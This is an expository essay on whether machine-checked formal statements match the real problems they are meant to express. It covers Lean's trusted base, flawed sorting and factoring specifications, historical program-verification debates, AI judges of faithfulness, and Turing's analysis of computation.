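# Does the formal statement match the real problem? The human judgment on which formal verification rests

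## What formal verification checks and what it leaves to a reader

Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to establish that a mathematical theorem holds or that a program or device behaves as it should. Someone first writes the claim in a formal language, which has a fixed grammar and an exact definition for every symbol. A person or a program then writes a proof in the same language, and software checks each step against fixed rules. Mathematicians use the method for proofs too long or intricate for referees to check with confidence. Engineers use it for software whose failure would do serious damage, such as cryptographic code and access-control systems. AI systems now write many of the proofs.

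The usual alternative for software is testing, which only samples a program's behaviour. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that if a program fails on one input in 10,000, then 1,000 tests on randomly chosen inputs will all pass with probability (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 90%. A proof covers every input, but it proves only one formal statement, and a reader has to judge whether that statement expresses what anyone wanted to know or needed to be true.

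### From a problem to a checked proof

Take the claim that every prime number above 2 is odd, an example from *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture of 2026. The claim as a mathematician has it in mind is the *intended problem*: what a person or community wants to know, or needs to hold, before anyone puts it into a formal language. In the formal language Lean the claim becomes

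`∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p`

which reads: for every natural number p, if p is prime and 2 is less than p, then p is odd. This line is a *formal statement*, and the term takes in all the definitions on which the line depends, here those of natural number, prime, odd and "less than".

A person or an AI system can translate the problem into a formal statement. When an AI system does it, the translation is called *autoformalization*. Either way, someone has to decide whether the formal statement means the same thing as its informal source. That property is called *faithfulness*, and the decision is the *correspondence judgment*. Lean does not check faithfulness. For example, the lecture includes a Lean theorem named `primes_are_odd` that assumes both that p is prime and that p equals 4. No number meets both conditions, so the conclusion follows trivially and Lean accepts the proof, even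 though the theorem is not the one about primes that its name suggests.

The next step is to write the proof in a *proof assistant*, software in which people write statements and proofs and which checks them mechanically. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are examples. Search programs and language models can also write the proof. Lean's *kernel*, a small program of roughly a couple of thousand lines by the lecture's estimate, checks every step. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) explains that faulty automation does no harm, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof whatever produced it, and that independently written checkers can repeat the check. A formal proof is one kind of *certificate*, a finite object that a mechanical checker can accept or reject for a given formal statement.

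The kernel works from *axioms*, statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones, which amount to ordinary classical mathematics. An author can add others, so a careful reader runs a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also shows whether any part of the proof is unfinished, because Lean treats `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing step, as an axiom.

Few authors define everything from scratch. Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and proofs written in Lean, held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions in July 2026, according to the lecture. The kernel checks the library's proofs like any others, but for a definition it can check only that the expression is well formed. Avigad and colleagues give the example of multiplication. If the symbol `mul` in a library stood for some other operation, a proof that `mul x y = mul y x` would not establish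 that multiplication is commutative. Users gain confidence in a definition by proving that it has the properties they expect.

The last step leads from an accepted proof to a claim about the world. For a theorem about primes it is a small step. For an engineered system it can be long, and the same paper shows how long. The company StarkWare makes software with which one party can convince others, on a blockchain, that a program ran to completion. To rely on the result, a user needs four things to hold:

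- the program's successful run implies the claim the user cares about;
- the compiler preserves the program's meaning;
- a certain set of algebraic constraints implies that the compiled code ran to its end;
- the cryptographic certificate guarantees those constraints.

The Lean proof by Avigad and colleagues concerns the step from the constraints to the run. They did not model some shared parts of the code, and the theorem assumes that those parts are correct. The proof also relies on a formal definition of how StarkWare's virtual machine moves from one state to the next, and someone has to compare that definition with the company's informal description. StarkWare's other safeguards are testing, code review, audits and peer review of the cryptography.

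### What a checked proof still takes on trust

The *trusted base* of a certificate is everything that the certificate does not itself check but that must be right for it to mean what people take it to mean. Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, sets out the trusted base for each of four increasingly strict checks in *Validating a Lean Proof*. A user can look for the check marks in the editor, list the axioms, run the stored proofs through the kernel again, or use a tool called comparator. With comparator, someone the user trusts first writes the formal statement in a separate file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through Lean's kernel, an outside checker or both, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The manual recommends comparator for high-risk cases, and its category of malicious input includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

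Even the strictest check relies on several assumptions: that Lean's logic is consistent, that comparator and its sandbox work, that no single bug affects all the checkers, and that the trusted file contains the right statement. The more elaborate tools reduce the technical risks. An outside checker, for instance, makes an undetected kernel bug less likely. But all four levels depend equally on the formal statement matching its intended meaning.

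Deliberate deception makes the reader's task harder. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, gives examples of declarations that are logically sound but misleading. In these examples, an author can redefine a notion so deep in the dependencies that no referee looks there, or hide a changed definition by using characters that look alike on the screen. A minimal checker does not protect against either method.

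Some authors now publish the trusted base, meaning what a reader must trust, along with the theorem. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a paper on finite fields, gives a full list of Lean's kernel, the axioms (including two published results that it cites without a formal proof), Lean's compiler and interpreter for 25 computations, and the formal statement of the main theorem, which uses four short definitions. The list omits the authors' Python programs and data because Lean checks whatever they produce. In *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), where AI agents produced some of the proofs, the authors accept responsibility for the definitions and for the claim that each formal statement expresses the mathematics they describe.

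### Verification and validation

Software engineers have called the two parts of this work verification and validation for decades. In 1984, Barry Boehm summed up validation as the question "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?" (quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*). NASA's systems engineering handbook uses nearly the same words. There, verification means evidence that the product meets every "shall" in the requirements document, and validation means showing that it does what its users need in the place where they will use it.

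Verification compares a program or system with its *specification*, which in formal work is a formal statement of what it must do, while validation compares the specification with the need. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), by an engineer who drafted NASA's explanation of the terms in the 1990s, calls verification relatively objective and validation "extremely subjective". He also objects to the textbook habit of validating only at the start and end of a project, since requirements change during the work, partly because the new software makes new things possible. In a reply to a reader, he attributes most software-related accidents to a failure to validate, though he gives no figures.

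A machine-checked proof is about the strongest form of verification available. Judging whether the formal statement matches the real problem is part of validation, and it can be harder than comparing two texts. *Intent Formalization* (2026) distinguishes autoformalization, which aims at full fidelity to a complete source text, from formalizing requests to a coding assistant, which are nearly always incomplete. A formal statement can match every word of such a request and still leave out something the user would have insisted on.

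### A worked example: specifying a sorting program

Sorting is a good test because almost everyone thinks they know what it means. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list, and specifies that the output must be in ascending order: for any two positions i and j in the output, if i comes before j, then the item at i is less than or equal to the item at j.

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list contains no two items in the wrong order, so the proof is trivial and a kernel will accept it. A slide from the University of Washington, *Another classic mis-specification*, gives a slightly more plausible program, which overwrites an array of n items with the numbers 1 to n. The output has the right length and is in order.

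*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives exact terms for the fault. They compare the set of input–output pairs that the user intends with the set that the formula allows. The formula is *sound* if everything it allows is intended, and *complete* if it allows everything intended. A correct formalization is both. "Ascending order" is complete, since every properly sorted output satisfies it, but unsound, since the empty list does too. Software can often compare two formulas, but it can't compare a formula with the intended set in this way, because only the user knows that set.

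The obvious fix is to add a second clause requiring the output to contain exactly the input's items, but this clause must be worded carefully. One natural version requires that an item occur in the output if and only if it occurs in the input. *Case Study: Quicksort*, from the tutorial for the verification language F*, starts with that version and points out that a program could still turn the list 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, because both lists have the same members. The tutorial later requires instead that every item occur the same number of times in the output as in the input, which makes the output a permutation (a rearrangement) of the input.

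The specification now fully determines the output for whole numbers, because a list of numbers can be put in ascending order in only one way. But people mostly sort records, such as patients by appointment date or customers by name, and for records the specification leaves several matters open.

Under the specification in the University of Texas at Austin's *specifications for a sorting program*, one record may precede another if both have the same key (the field by which the program sorts) or if its key comes earlier in the sort order. Records with equal keys may therefore appear in any order. If a clinic sorts an alphabetical list of patients by date, the staff will probably expect patients with the same date to stay in alphabetical order. Programmers call this stable sorting, and specifying it requires a further clause relating the output to the original positions.

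A reader also has to check the sort order. The Texas specification leaves "comes before" to a separate definition, and every theorem about the program depends on that definition. If it compares the numerical codes that computers use for characters, Élodie comes after Zoe, because É has a higher code than Z. A French reader expects Élodie among the E's. Swedish puts ö at the end of the alphabet, while German dictionaries treat it as a kind of o. A proof that the program sorts correctly works for any of these orders, so it doesn't help the reader choose among them.

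The specification so far does not limit time or memory. A program that tries every rearrangement of its input until it finds one in ascending order meets the specification, but for 20 items it may have to try about 2.4 billion billion of them. Numbers in a computer also have a maximum size, unlike whole numbers in mathematics. Amrollahi and colleagues recall that the binary search in Java's standard library, a routine for finding an item in a sorted array, contained an overflow bug for nearly a decade. It added two positions before halving the sum, and on very large arrays the sum exceeded the maximum. They count this among the bugs that a specification catches, but that is true only if the specification models fixed-size numbers, because the faulty code could be proved correct for unbounded integers.

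Each added clause repairs an omission that someone noticed, usually by thinking of an absurd program that the existing clauses allowed. There is no guarantee that any clause is the last one needed. AI systems make similar omissions when they write specifications. In one case from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark for this task, two paired numbers were supposed to have no common factor above 1. The model's specification required only that they not both be even, so it allowed the pair 3 and 6. On another problem, a model made the opposite mistake and wrote a specification so elaborate that it rejected correct solutions.

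### Short statements, long proofs

The usual justification for this division of labour is that proofs can be far longer than the statements they prove. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof of this one-line statement takes hundreds of pages. Other formal proofs are far longer, and one from 2026 runs to about 17 million lines. If the kernel checks the proof, the reader has to check only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Miranda sees this as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose arguments are too long for anyone to follow. He concedes that translation is hard and that a wrong statement with a valid proof "is worse than no proof at all".

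Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, compared the sizes of the proofs and statements for ten results in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. By this measure, a reader needs to look at about a quarter of one percent of the material.

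A short theorem statement can depend on many definitions. The twelve statement files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 local definitions, which the reader must compare one by one with the standard notions. A result on Ramsey numbers needs only three local definitions, while one on the computational difficulty of the closest vector problem needs forty, including the file's own versions of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and of the complexity class NP. The figure of 55.6 kilobytes also understates how much material the statements depend on, because every file imports Mathlib and the local definitions build on the library's.

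Library definitions can also surprise a reader. Lean requires a function to return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary *junk value* where mathematics leaves the result undefined. Division by zero and the logarithm of zero both give 0. In an example from the lecture on autoformalization, exp(½ log x) equals the square root of x for positive x, but at x = 0 the junk value makes it exp(0), which is 1, while the square root of 0 is 0. Someone who assumes the formula has its usual meaning will miss this. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) notes that a Lean theorem about an integral likewise relies on Mathlib's definition, so anyone who has another integral in mind must first prove that the two agree.

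Mathlib's definitions have many users, who tend to notice a bad one when an expected property fails to follow from it, while a definition local to one project has only that project's readers to catch its errors. One of the August statements, on a conjecture in operator algebras, is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi think that checking it requires a specialist in the field who also reads Lean fluently. They estimate, without having timed anyone, that such a person could read it in an afternoon but would need days to certify that it matches the conjecture.

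## The argument that no certificate can establish the match

A reader who doubts a formal statement S might ask for a second certificate, to show that S matches the intended problem P. There is a short argument that nobody can supply one.

1. A mechanical checker works only on formal sentences.
2. P is not a formal sentence, because it comes before any translation into a formal language.
3. To certify that S matches P, someone must therefore write a formal sentence P′ to take P's place.
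4. A certificate can then show that S and P′ are equivalent, meaning that each follows from the other.
5. Whether P′ matches P is still open, and it is the same kind of question as whether S matches P.
6. A further sentence P″, proved equivalent to P′, leaves the same question about P″, and so on for any number of sentences.

Suppose S is the sorting specification that requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain every item as often as the input does. A colleague who distrusts it writes P′ from scratch. She defines a list as sorted if it has at most one item, or if its first item is no larger than its second and the rest of the list is sorted. She also requires that swaps of neighbouring items can turn the input into the output. The two formulas look different, but a proof assistant can confirm that they are equivalent, which is some reason to think that neither author made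 a slip. But both formulas allow patients with the same appointment date to appear in any order. If the clinic wanted those patients in alphabetical order, the proof of equivalence would not reveal the omission.

The argument depends on the fact that the real problem is not a sentence of any formal system, and not on any weakness in formal logic. Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern sentences that a particular formal system can neither prove nor refute. A stronger system may settle those sentences, but it does not help in comparing a formal statement with an informal problem. Logicians do have arguments that link an informal idea to a formal one, but these start from premises about the informal idea that someone has to accept without formal proof.

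### The informal step in early criticism of program verification

Computer scientists have made versions of this argument since the 1970s, usually mixed with logically separate objections to program verification.

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) opens with a quotation from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. Rosser addresses someone who proposes to replace Rosser's vague feeling for logical correctness with an exact definition, and asks, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" The paper later applies the point to software. A program's requirement is informal and the program is formal, so someone has to pass from one to the other, and that step "must necessarily be informal". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought this self-evident and were dismayed that some colleagues disputed it.

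De Millo and colleagues gave the point only one paragraph, though, and did not rest their case on it. They wrote that, as antiformalists, they had no objection to an informal step and only wondered how formalists accounted for it. Their main argument was that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, retold it, generalized it and used it, and they thought no one would ever do this for the verification of a program. They imagined a programmer submitting 300 lines of code and getting back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". They also considered fully automatic verification out of the question. That part of the paper is much less convincing now that small kernels check enormous proofs and AI systems write many of them.

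Their remarks on specifications have held up better. They reported that the payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and that the specification of a compiler or an operating system filled volumes that nobody believed to be complete. They also wrote that the specifications of real systems were often about as long as the systems and changed daily or even hourly. Where that is true, the reader loses the advantage of a one-line theorem with a long proof, because the specification, which a human must judge, is also long.

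In a note on the *Letter to the Editor* he sent to the journal in 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport says the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. In his view, it contrasted a sensible engineering approach that ignored verification with an unrealistic idea of verification held only by the most naive supporters of the field, though he admits there were quite a few of them. A less naive supporter could accept the informal step and still value the proof.

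The gap looks wider when a system has to act in the world. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large force of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. The officials who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) concluded that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented the false alarm.

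Smith's reason is that before people write a program, they form a model of its surroundings that keeps some features and drops the rest. For instance, the designers of a traffic light that detects cars by their metal have a model in which everything on the road contains plenty of it, so cyclists are left waiting at the red light. Programmers then write both the program and its specification in terms of the model, so anything the model leaves out, such as the moon, is also missing from the specification. A correctness proof shows that anything which obeys the program also satisfies the specification. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since the proof compares two formal descriptions of much the same sort and doesn't cover the relation between the model and the world.

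He gives a small example of how a specification can miss even a simple intention. Someone wants a program that factors a number C, and specifies that it must produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. She writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14, and for any C it returns 1 and C. She adds the condition that neither A nor B may equal 1, but this still allows −1 and −14. A third version might require both numbers to be greater than 1, but that is too strict, because no program can meet it when C is prime.

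There is no obvious end to what a specification for a physical product leaves out. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator under a contract that requires a temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, power use of no more than 200 watts, a cost under $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. Those clauses don't exclude a cold plastic bag, or a refrigerator that fires projectiles when someone opens the door, though the buyer would not be happy with either. The temperature clause is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will go outside that range when the owner unplugs it or runs a toaster inside. Smith thinks contracts work because the people reading them use common sense to fill in what isn't written down.

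The factoring program and the Thule alarm failed for different reasons. The programmer knew what she wanted but failed to write it down. The Thule designers wanted an alarm that sounded only for missiles, and could have said so, but they did not know enough about what else, such as the moon, would return a radar signal. For a system that acts in the world, the correspondence judgment therefore requires knowledge of facts as well as of meanings. Smith thought mathematics largely avoids this difficulty because its subject matter, at least to a first approximation, consists of abstract structures. Someone who checks a formal version of a theorem still has to understand what mathematicians mean by it, but does not need to know facts about the physical world.

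### Fetzer and the physical machine

The best-known dispute of the period was about a different question, whether anyone can guarantee how a program will perform. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that the field confused algorithms with programs. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program, as Fetzer used the word, is a causal model of such a structure, and deduction cannot establish how it will perform. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

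The factoring program shows how this differs from the argument about matching. Fetzer worries that a chip may fail and print 3 and 7 even though the program is right. In Smith's example, the chip works perfectly and prints 1 and 14. A chip could still fail if the specification expressed the intended problem exactly, and the gap between S and P exists even for theorems that have nothing to do with machines. An engineer can guard against faulty hardware by running the same check on different machines, but that doesn't help if the formal statement is wrong, because every machine will accept it.

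Fetzer's article drew angry replies. The letter *Editorial Process Verification* called it a gross misunderstanding and objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer protested in an online discussion that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. On that reading, the two sides disagreed mainly about what verification researchers had promised.

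Three decades later, in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) offered a short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it and the proof takes one step. This shows that verification is possible in a very thin sense, but it does not address Fetzer's doubts about hardware. The proof is also the extreme case of a valid certificate that gives no information about the program.

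### Pollack's two questions

Robert Pollack, a computer scientist who worked on proof assistants, gave the clearest statement of the argument in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997). He imagines that someone hands over computer files and says they contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The recipient has to answer two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files really contain a derivation in the given formal system, and a machine can settle that. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formula at the end means what its author claims. Pollack writes that this question "cannot be answered by a machine, as one side of the 'equivalence' is informal". He adds that discussions of the reliability of formal proof sometimes overlook the second question.

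To answer the second question, the recipient can skip the proof and read only the statement, the assumptions and the definitions. Even this reading relies on software, because the checker works on an internal representation of the formula while the person sees a string of characters. A reader who does not understand how the two are related has no grounds for believing anything the checker reports.

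Pollack was partly replying to De Millo and colleagues. He agreed that mathematicians gain confidence through a social process, but denied that they must take a machine-checked proof on faith. Anyone can run the files through an independent checker, and readers can discuss the formal statement as they would discuss a theorem in a journal. He concluded that the question of meaning is no harder for a formal proof than for an ordinary one, since the reader of an ordinary proof also has to understand what it claims to prove.

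That is right for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the formal statement differs little from the informal one. It is less convincing for the closest vector result, which has forty local definitions, because the reader of a journal article would have taken concepts like a Turing machine for granted. Pollack saw this difficulty and proposed solving it with shared libraries, which Mathlib has since become an example of.

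Pollack faced a second regress in trusting the checker. One might verify the software and hardware it runs on, but that verification is another long proof and needs its own trusted checker. He asked for a checking program short enough for a person to read and understand, but he had no such solution for the hardware. He conceded that belief in a machine-checked proof depends on empirical knowledge of the physical world in a way that belief in an ordinary proof does not. This is Fetzer's gap, which Pollack calls the formal–physical gap and distinguishes from the formal–informal gap between a formula and its meaning.

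In *Specifications are necessarily informal*, Le Charlier and Flener (1998) drew the most radical conclusion, that nobody can write a specification in a strictly formal language. Their reason was that a specification, as they understood it, has to make precise the link between a formal program and its informal purpose. They also held that people can argue for a program's correctness only by non-formal reasoning, which should be as explicit as possible. On most other points they agreed with supporters of formal methods.

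By contrast, Bernot (1996) argued for formal specifications and called the correctness of a program without one "a non-sense". But Bernot (1994) had already pointed out that the highest-level formal specification has nothing formal above it, so one can compare it only with something informal, such as "what we have in mind". Both sides therefore accept that there is an informal step, and much of their disagreement is about whether the words "specification" and "correct" apply before that step or after it. Le Charlier and Flener go further than the six-step argument allows if they mean that every part of a correctness argument has to be informal, because once a formal statement exists, a kernel can check that a program meets it.

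### Problems that are formal from birth, and statements that people adopt

The second step of the argument assumes that the intended problem is not a formal sentence, but sometimes it is. A logician may want to know whether a particular string of symbols has a derivation in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. A prover's developer may want to know whether the program can prove a given line of Lean. In these cases S and P are the same, so no translation takes place and the argument does not apply.

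Pollack suggests in a footnote that all of mathematics might reach this condition in a possibly distant future. If mathematicians worked entirely with accepted formal definitions, they would state new conjectures formally from the start, and nobody would ask whether some string of symbols was really Fermat's Last Theorem. By then, he says, people would already have bridged the gap "at some foundational level". So they would still have made the judgment, but only once, for the basic definitions, and later mathematicians would inherit the result.

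Even then it would not disappear from daily work, because a statement first written in a formal language may not express what the writer meant. The programmer in Smith's example might have typed A × B = C before putting her wish into English, and the formula would have been just as wrong. A problem is formal from the start only if the person cares about the formal sentence itself, whatever it turns out to imply. Many formal problems matter because they represent something else. A company that uses a solver to check whether a large logical formula can be made true usually wants to know whether it can staff its shifts, and somebody has to judge whether the formula describes those shifts.

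The person who has the problem can also close the gap by reading S and declaring that from now on S is what she wants. The match then holds because she says so. Two companies do this when they sign a contract and agree to be bound by its text. It works well where little outside the text is at stake, as with the rules of a game or a programming competition.

Adoption is a human act, however, and it does not produce a certificate of the match. Someone who adopts a statement without seeing all its consequences may regret it. The programmer could declare that 1 and 14 count as the factors she asked for, but she would still have no use for the program. The buyer who adopts the refrigerator contract has to accept whatever the supplier delivers under it. Only the person who has the problem can adopt a statement this way, and nobody has the authority to declare on behalf of all mathematicians that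 some formula is Fermat's Last Theorem. If the formula differs from what they mean by the name, they will say that the author proved something else.

### Tests in place of judgment

People often discover by trying examples that a specification is wrong, as happened with the number 14. That suggests replacing the judgment with a list of tests and accepting S if it gives the right answer in every case.

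The logical difficulty is that any finite list of tests fits many specifications. Suppose that the tests require a function to turn 1 into 1, 2 into 4 and 3 into 9. Squaring passes. So does the function

x² + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for every value of k, because the added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At 4 the functions come apart: squaring gives 16, and the version with k = 1 gives 22. A fourth test would remove this rival and leave infinitely many others. Only when the possible inputs are few enough to list can tests settle the matter completely. A function of three yes-or-no inputs has eight cases, and a table of eight correct answers fully specifies it.

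Even with such a table, somebody has to decide which answers are correct. A test pairs an input with an expected output, which records what someone thinks the problem requires. Tests therefore divide the correspondence judgment into many small judgments without removing it. This can still help a great deal, because people are often better at judging cases than at writing general rules. The programmer who forgot to exclude 1 from her specification knew as soon as she saw 1 and 14 that this was not what she wanted.

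Bernot recommended checking a specification by trying to prove the properties it is expected to have, as users of a library do with its definitions. If the proof fails, the specification is probably wrong or incomplete. He described the result as partial validation, since proving the chosen properties does not show that they were the right ones to check.

Where testing takes place also matters for a system that acts in the world. Smith warned that a simulation tests only how the program relates to the model, because the programmers build the simulation from the same kind of model. A simulation of the radar station at Thule would have included a moonrise only if somebody had thought to include it. Testing a system where it will be used does test the model, and Smith thought proof could at best supplement such experience. He hoped that the missile-defence software the United States was then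 planning would never be tested this way.

### Could an AI system judge?

Pollack wrote that a machine cannot answer the question of what a formal theorem means, because one side of the comparison is informal. That reason rules out a proof checker, but not a program that reads an English statement and a Lean statement and gives an opinion on whether they match. No such program existed in 1997, but language models now do this routinely, and nothing in the six steps requires the judge to be human.

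An AI judge's verdict does not certify the match. One could, in principle, formally prove that a certain model, given a certain pair of texts, outputs the word "faithful", but the proof would not show that the model's output is a good guide to faithfulness. The verdict has the same standing as a colleague's opinion and deserves as much weight as the judge's track record justifies. Researchers have begun to measure that record.

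The question involves authority over what was meant as well as skill at judging, and Smith describes a case in which it is far from clear who has that authority. The people want peace. The president thinks that peace requires a strong defence, and the defence department thinks that a strong defence requires nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for a system that monitors radar signals, a computer company agrees to respond to six radar patterns, and at the end of the chain a technician has to write a program that reacts to the difference between two volts and four. If a correct program is one that does what was intended, Smith asks, "whose intent matters?" A specification could match the technician's instructions perfectly and fail everyone else in the chain, and greater skill in comparing texts would not settle whose intention counts.

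The sorting program for the clinic is a more everyday case. An AI system that has seen thousands of appointment lists may well be better than anyone in the room at predicting how the staff want patients with the same date to be ordered. But if it predicts alphabetical order and the staff, when asked, say they want the most urgent patient first, the prediction was wrong, however reasonable it looked. The prediction was evidence of what the staff wanted, but their own answer settles the question.

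The people whose intention a formal statement must capture may be poor judges of that statement. The staff know what order they want but probably cannot read Lean. It would be sensible for the AI system to work out what the specification implies in particular cases and ask the staff, in plain language, whether those results are what they want. The staff might also tell it to choose whatever order it thinks best, but they would then be accepting its choice in advance and could regret it, as people can when they sign a contract without reading it.

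Miranda suspects that machines may face a deeper limit. He does not know whether they could learn to ask the right question on people's behalf, but thinks that if they cannot, the obstacle will be what they are made of rather than how capable they are, because knowing what a human wants "may be inseparable from being one". This is a conjecture about skill, and better AI judges would be evidence against it. The point about authority does not depend on it. Even if an AI system always predicted correctly what a person wanted, its predictions would be correct because the person wanted those things. If an AI system posed a question of its own, it would have the same authority over what the question meant.

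Nobody has this kind of authority over facts about the world. No declaration by the generals or programmers at Thule could have settled whether the moon reflects radar, and a judge who knew more, human or artificial, would have done better on that question.

### Two formalizers who agree

The argument rules out a certificate of the match, but it implies nothing about how often people get the match wrong or whether they can learn to make fewer mistakes.

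Formal work may itself improve the judgment. *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of a paper by the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, describes a programming problem that Peter Naur had published with an inadequate specification. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart replaced it with a new one in English. Meyer thought theirs was about as careful as any natural-language specification ever written, so he used it to show what formal notation could still add. Bernot likewise observed in his own work that someone writing a formal specification must deal with many special cases that would otherwise be forgotten or left ambiguous. Smith, despite his doubts, agreed that people often find errors in a program or its model while trying to construct the proof.

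Bernot also mentioned that two formal texts can validate each other. This happens in steps 3 and 4 of the argument, where somebody writes P′ independently and proves it equivalent to S. The proof cannot establish that either statement matches P, but it can make a match much more likely. How much more likely depends on whether the two formalizers tend to make the same mistakes.

For example, suppose that two formalizers, A and B, each translate the same 100,000 problems and get 5% of them wrong. Suppose also that any two correct translations of a problem are equivalent, and that a prover always proves that two statements are equivalent when they are.

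In the favourable case, A and B make independent errors. Both are right on 90,250 problems (95% of 95%) and both are wrong on 250 (5% of 5%). Two wrong translations usually differ, so suppose that they coincide one time in ten. A and B then agree on the same wrong statement for 25 problems.

A is wrong on 5,000 problems. In the unfavourable case, B makes the same mistake on 2,500 of them and translates the other 2,500 correctly. B's remaining 2,500 errors are on problems that A translated correctly, so both are right on 92,500.

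| Out of 100,000 problems | Independent errors | Half of A's errors repeated by B |
|---|---|---|
| Both statements correct | 90,250 | 92,500 |
| Same error in both statements | 25 | 2,500 |
| Statements proved equivalent | 90,275 | 95,000 |
| Share of equivalent pairs that are wrong | about 0.03% | about 2.6% |

A reader who relies on one formalizer runs a 5% risk of a wrong statement. If A's and B's errors are independent, a proof that their statements are equivalent reduces that risk by a factor of about 180. If B repeats half of A's errors, the proof only cuts the risk roughly in half. The certificate looks the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only that the kernel accepted it cannot tell which risk applies.

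De Millo and colleagues raised this problem in 1979 for programs and specifications. They wrote that proving the two agree has value only if people derived them independently, which people do not do in real projects. When a program fails, people change it to fit the specification, or they change the specification based on what they learned about the program from the failure. Smith observed that authors who cannot complete a proof usually adjust both the program and the specification until they converge.

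Two formalizers can lose their independence in less visible ways. They may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, or import the same library definition and overlook the same junk value. Two AI systems trained on similar text, or two runs of one system, have further reasons to err alike, so a hundred runs that agree may provide little more evidence than one. The rate of agreement does not show how often formalizers share an error, because shared errors and shared successes both count as agreement. To estimate how often they do, someone has to sample the statements on which they agree and judge whether each matches its problem.

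## Arguments that link an informal idea to a formal one: computability and logical validity

Almost every logician accepts that formal definitions capture what people mean by two informal ideas: computing something by a fixed step-by-step method, and a conclusion following from its premises. Logicians came to accept these matches through arguments about the ideas themselves, some of which are nearly as convincing as a proof. No certificate established either match, since one side of each is informal.

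The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following fixed rules with unlimited time and paper. Hardly anyone disputes the converse, because a person can carry out a Turing machine's instructions by hand.

The thesis matters most for proofs that something is impossible. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given formula of elementary logic is valid. Someone who found such a procedure could show it to others, who would recognise it without a formal definition of "procedure". But a proof that no such procedure exists has to cover every possible procedure, so it needs a formal definition. If that definition is too narrow, a procedure that falls outside it might still decide validity.

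### Turing's analysis of a person computing

In 1936, Alonzo Church proposed defining the computable functions as the recursive ones, whose values a person can work out from a finite set of equations. Emil Post objected that calling this a definition hid a discovery about the limits of human mathematics, one that needed "continual verification". *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) quotes the exchange.

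Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person doing a calculation, whom he called the computer. He simplified the features of this person's situation one at a time, arguing that no simplification reduced what the person could compute.

1. The person writes symbols on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. Using two dimensions is convenient but avoidable, so the paper can be a tape, one square wide.
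2. There are finitely many different symbols. With infinitely many, some would differ too little to tell apart. The limit costs little, because the person can use strings of symbols, as people do when they write large numbers.
3. At any moment the person can take in at most some fixed number of squares. To see more, they look again.
4. The person has finitely many relevant states of mind, for the same reason that there are finitely many symbols. Someone who needs more can write more down.
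5. The work breaks up into steps so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each step, the person changes at most one symbol or looks at a new square within a fixed distance of those already in view. Their state of mind may change too.
6. The state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step.

A machine can do the same work if it has one internal setting for each state of mind and scans the same number of squares. Turing adds that his standard machines, which scan one square at a time, can compute whatever this machine computes.

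He also considers the objection to step 5 that a person might jump straight to a distant square because it carries a special mark. If the marks are single symbols, there are only finitely many of them, and he can add the marked squares to those in view. If a mark is a long string, recognising it takes more than one step. A reader can find Theorem 12 in a paper at a glance, but to find Theorem 157767733443477 they would have to compare two numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil, which a machine can also do.

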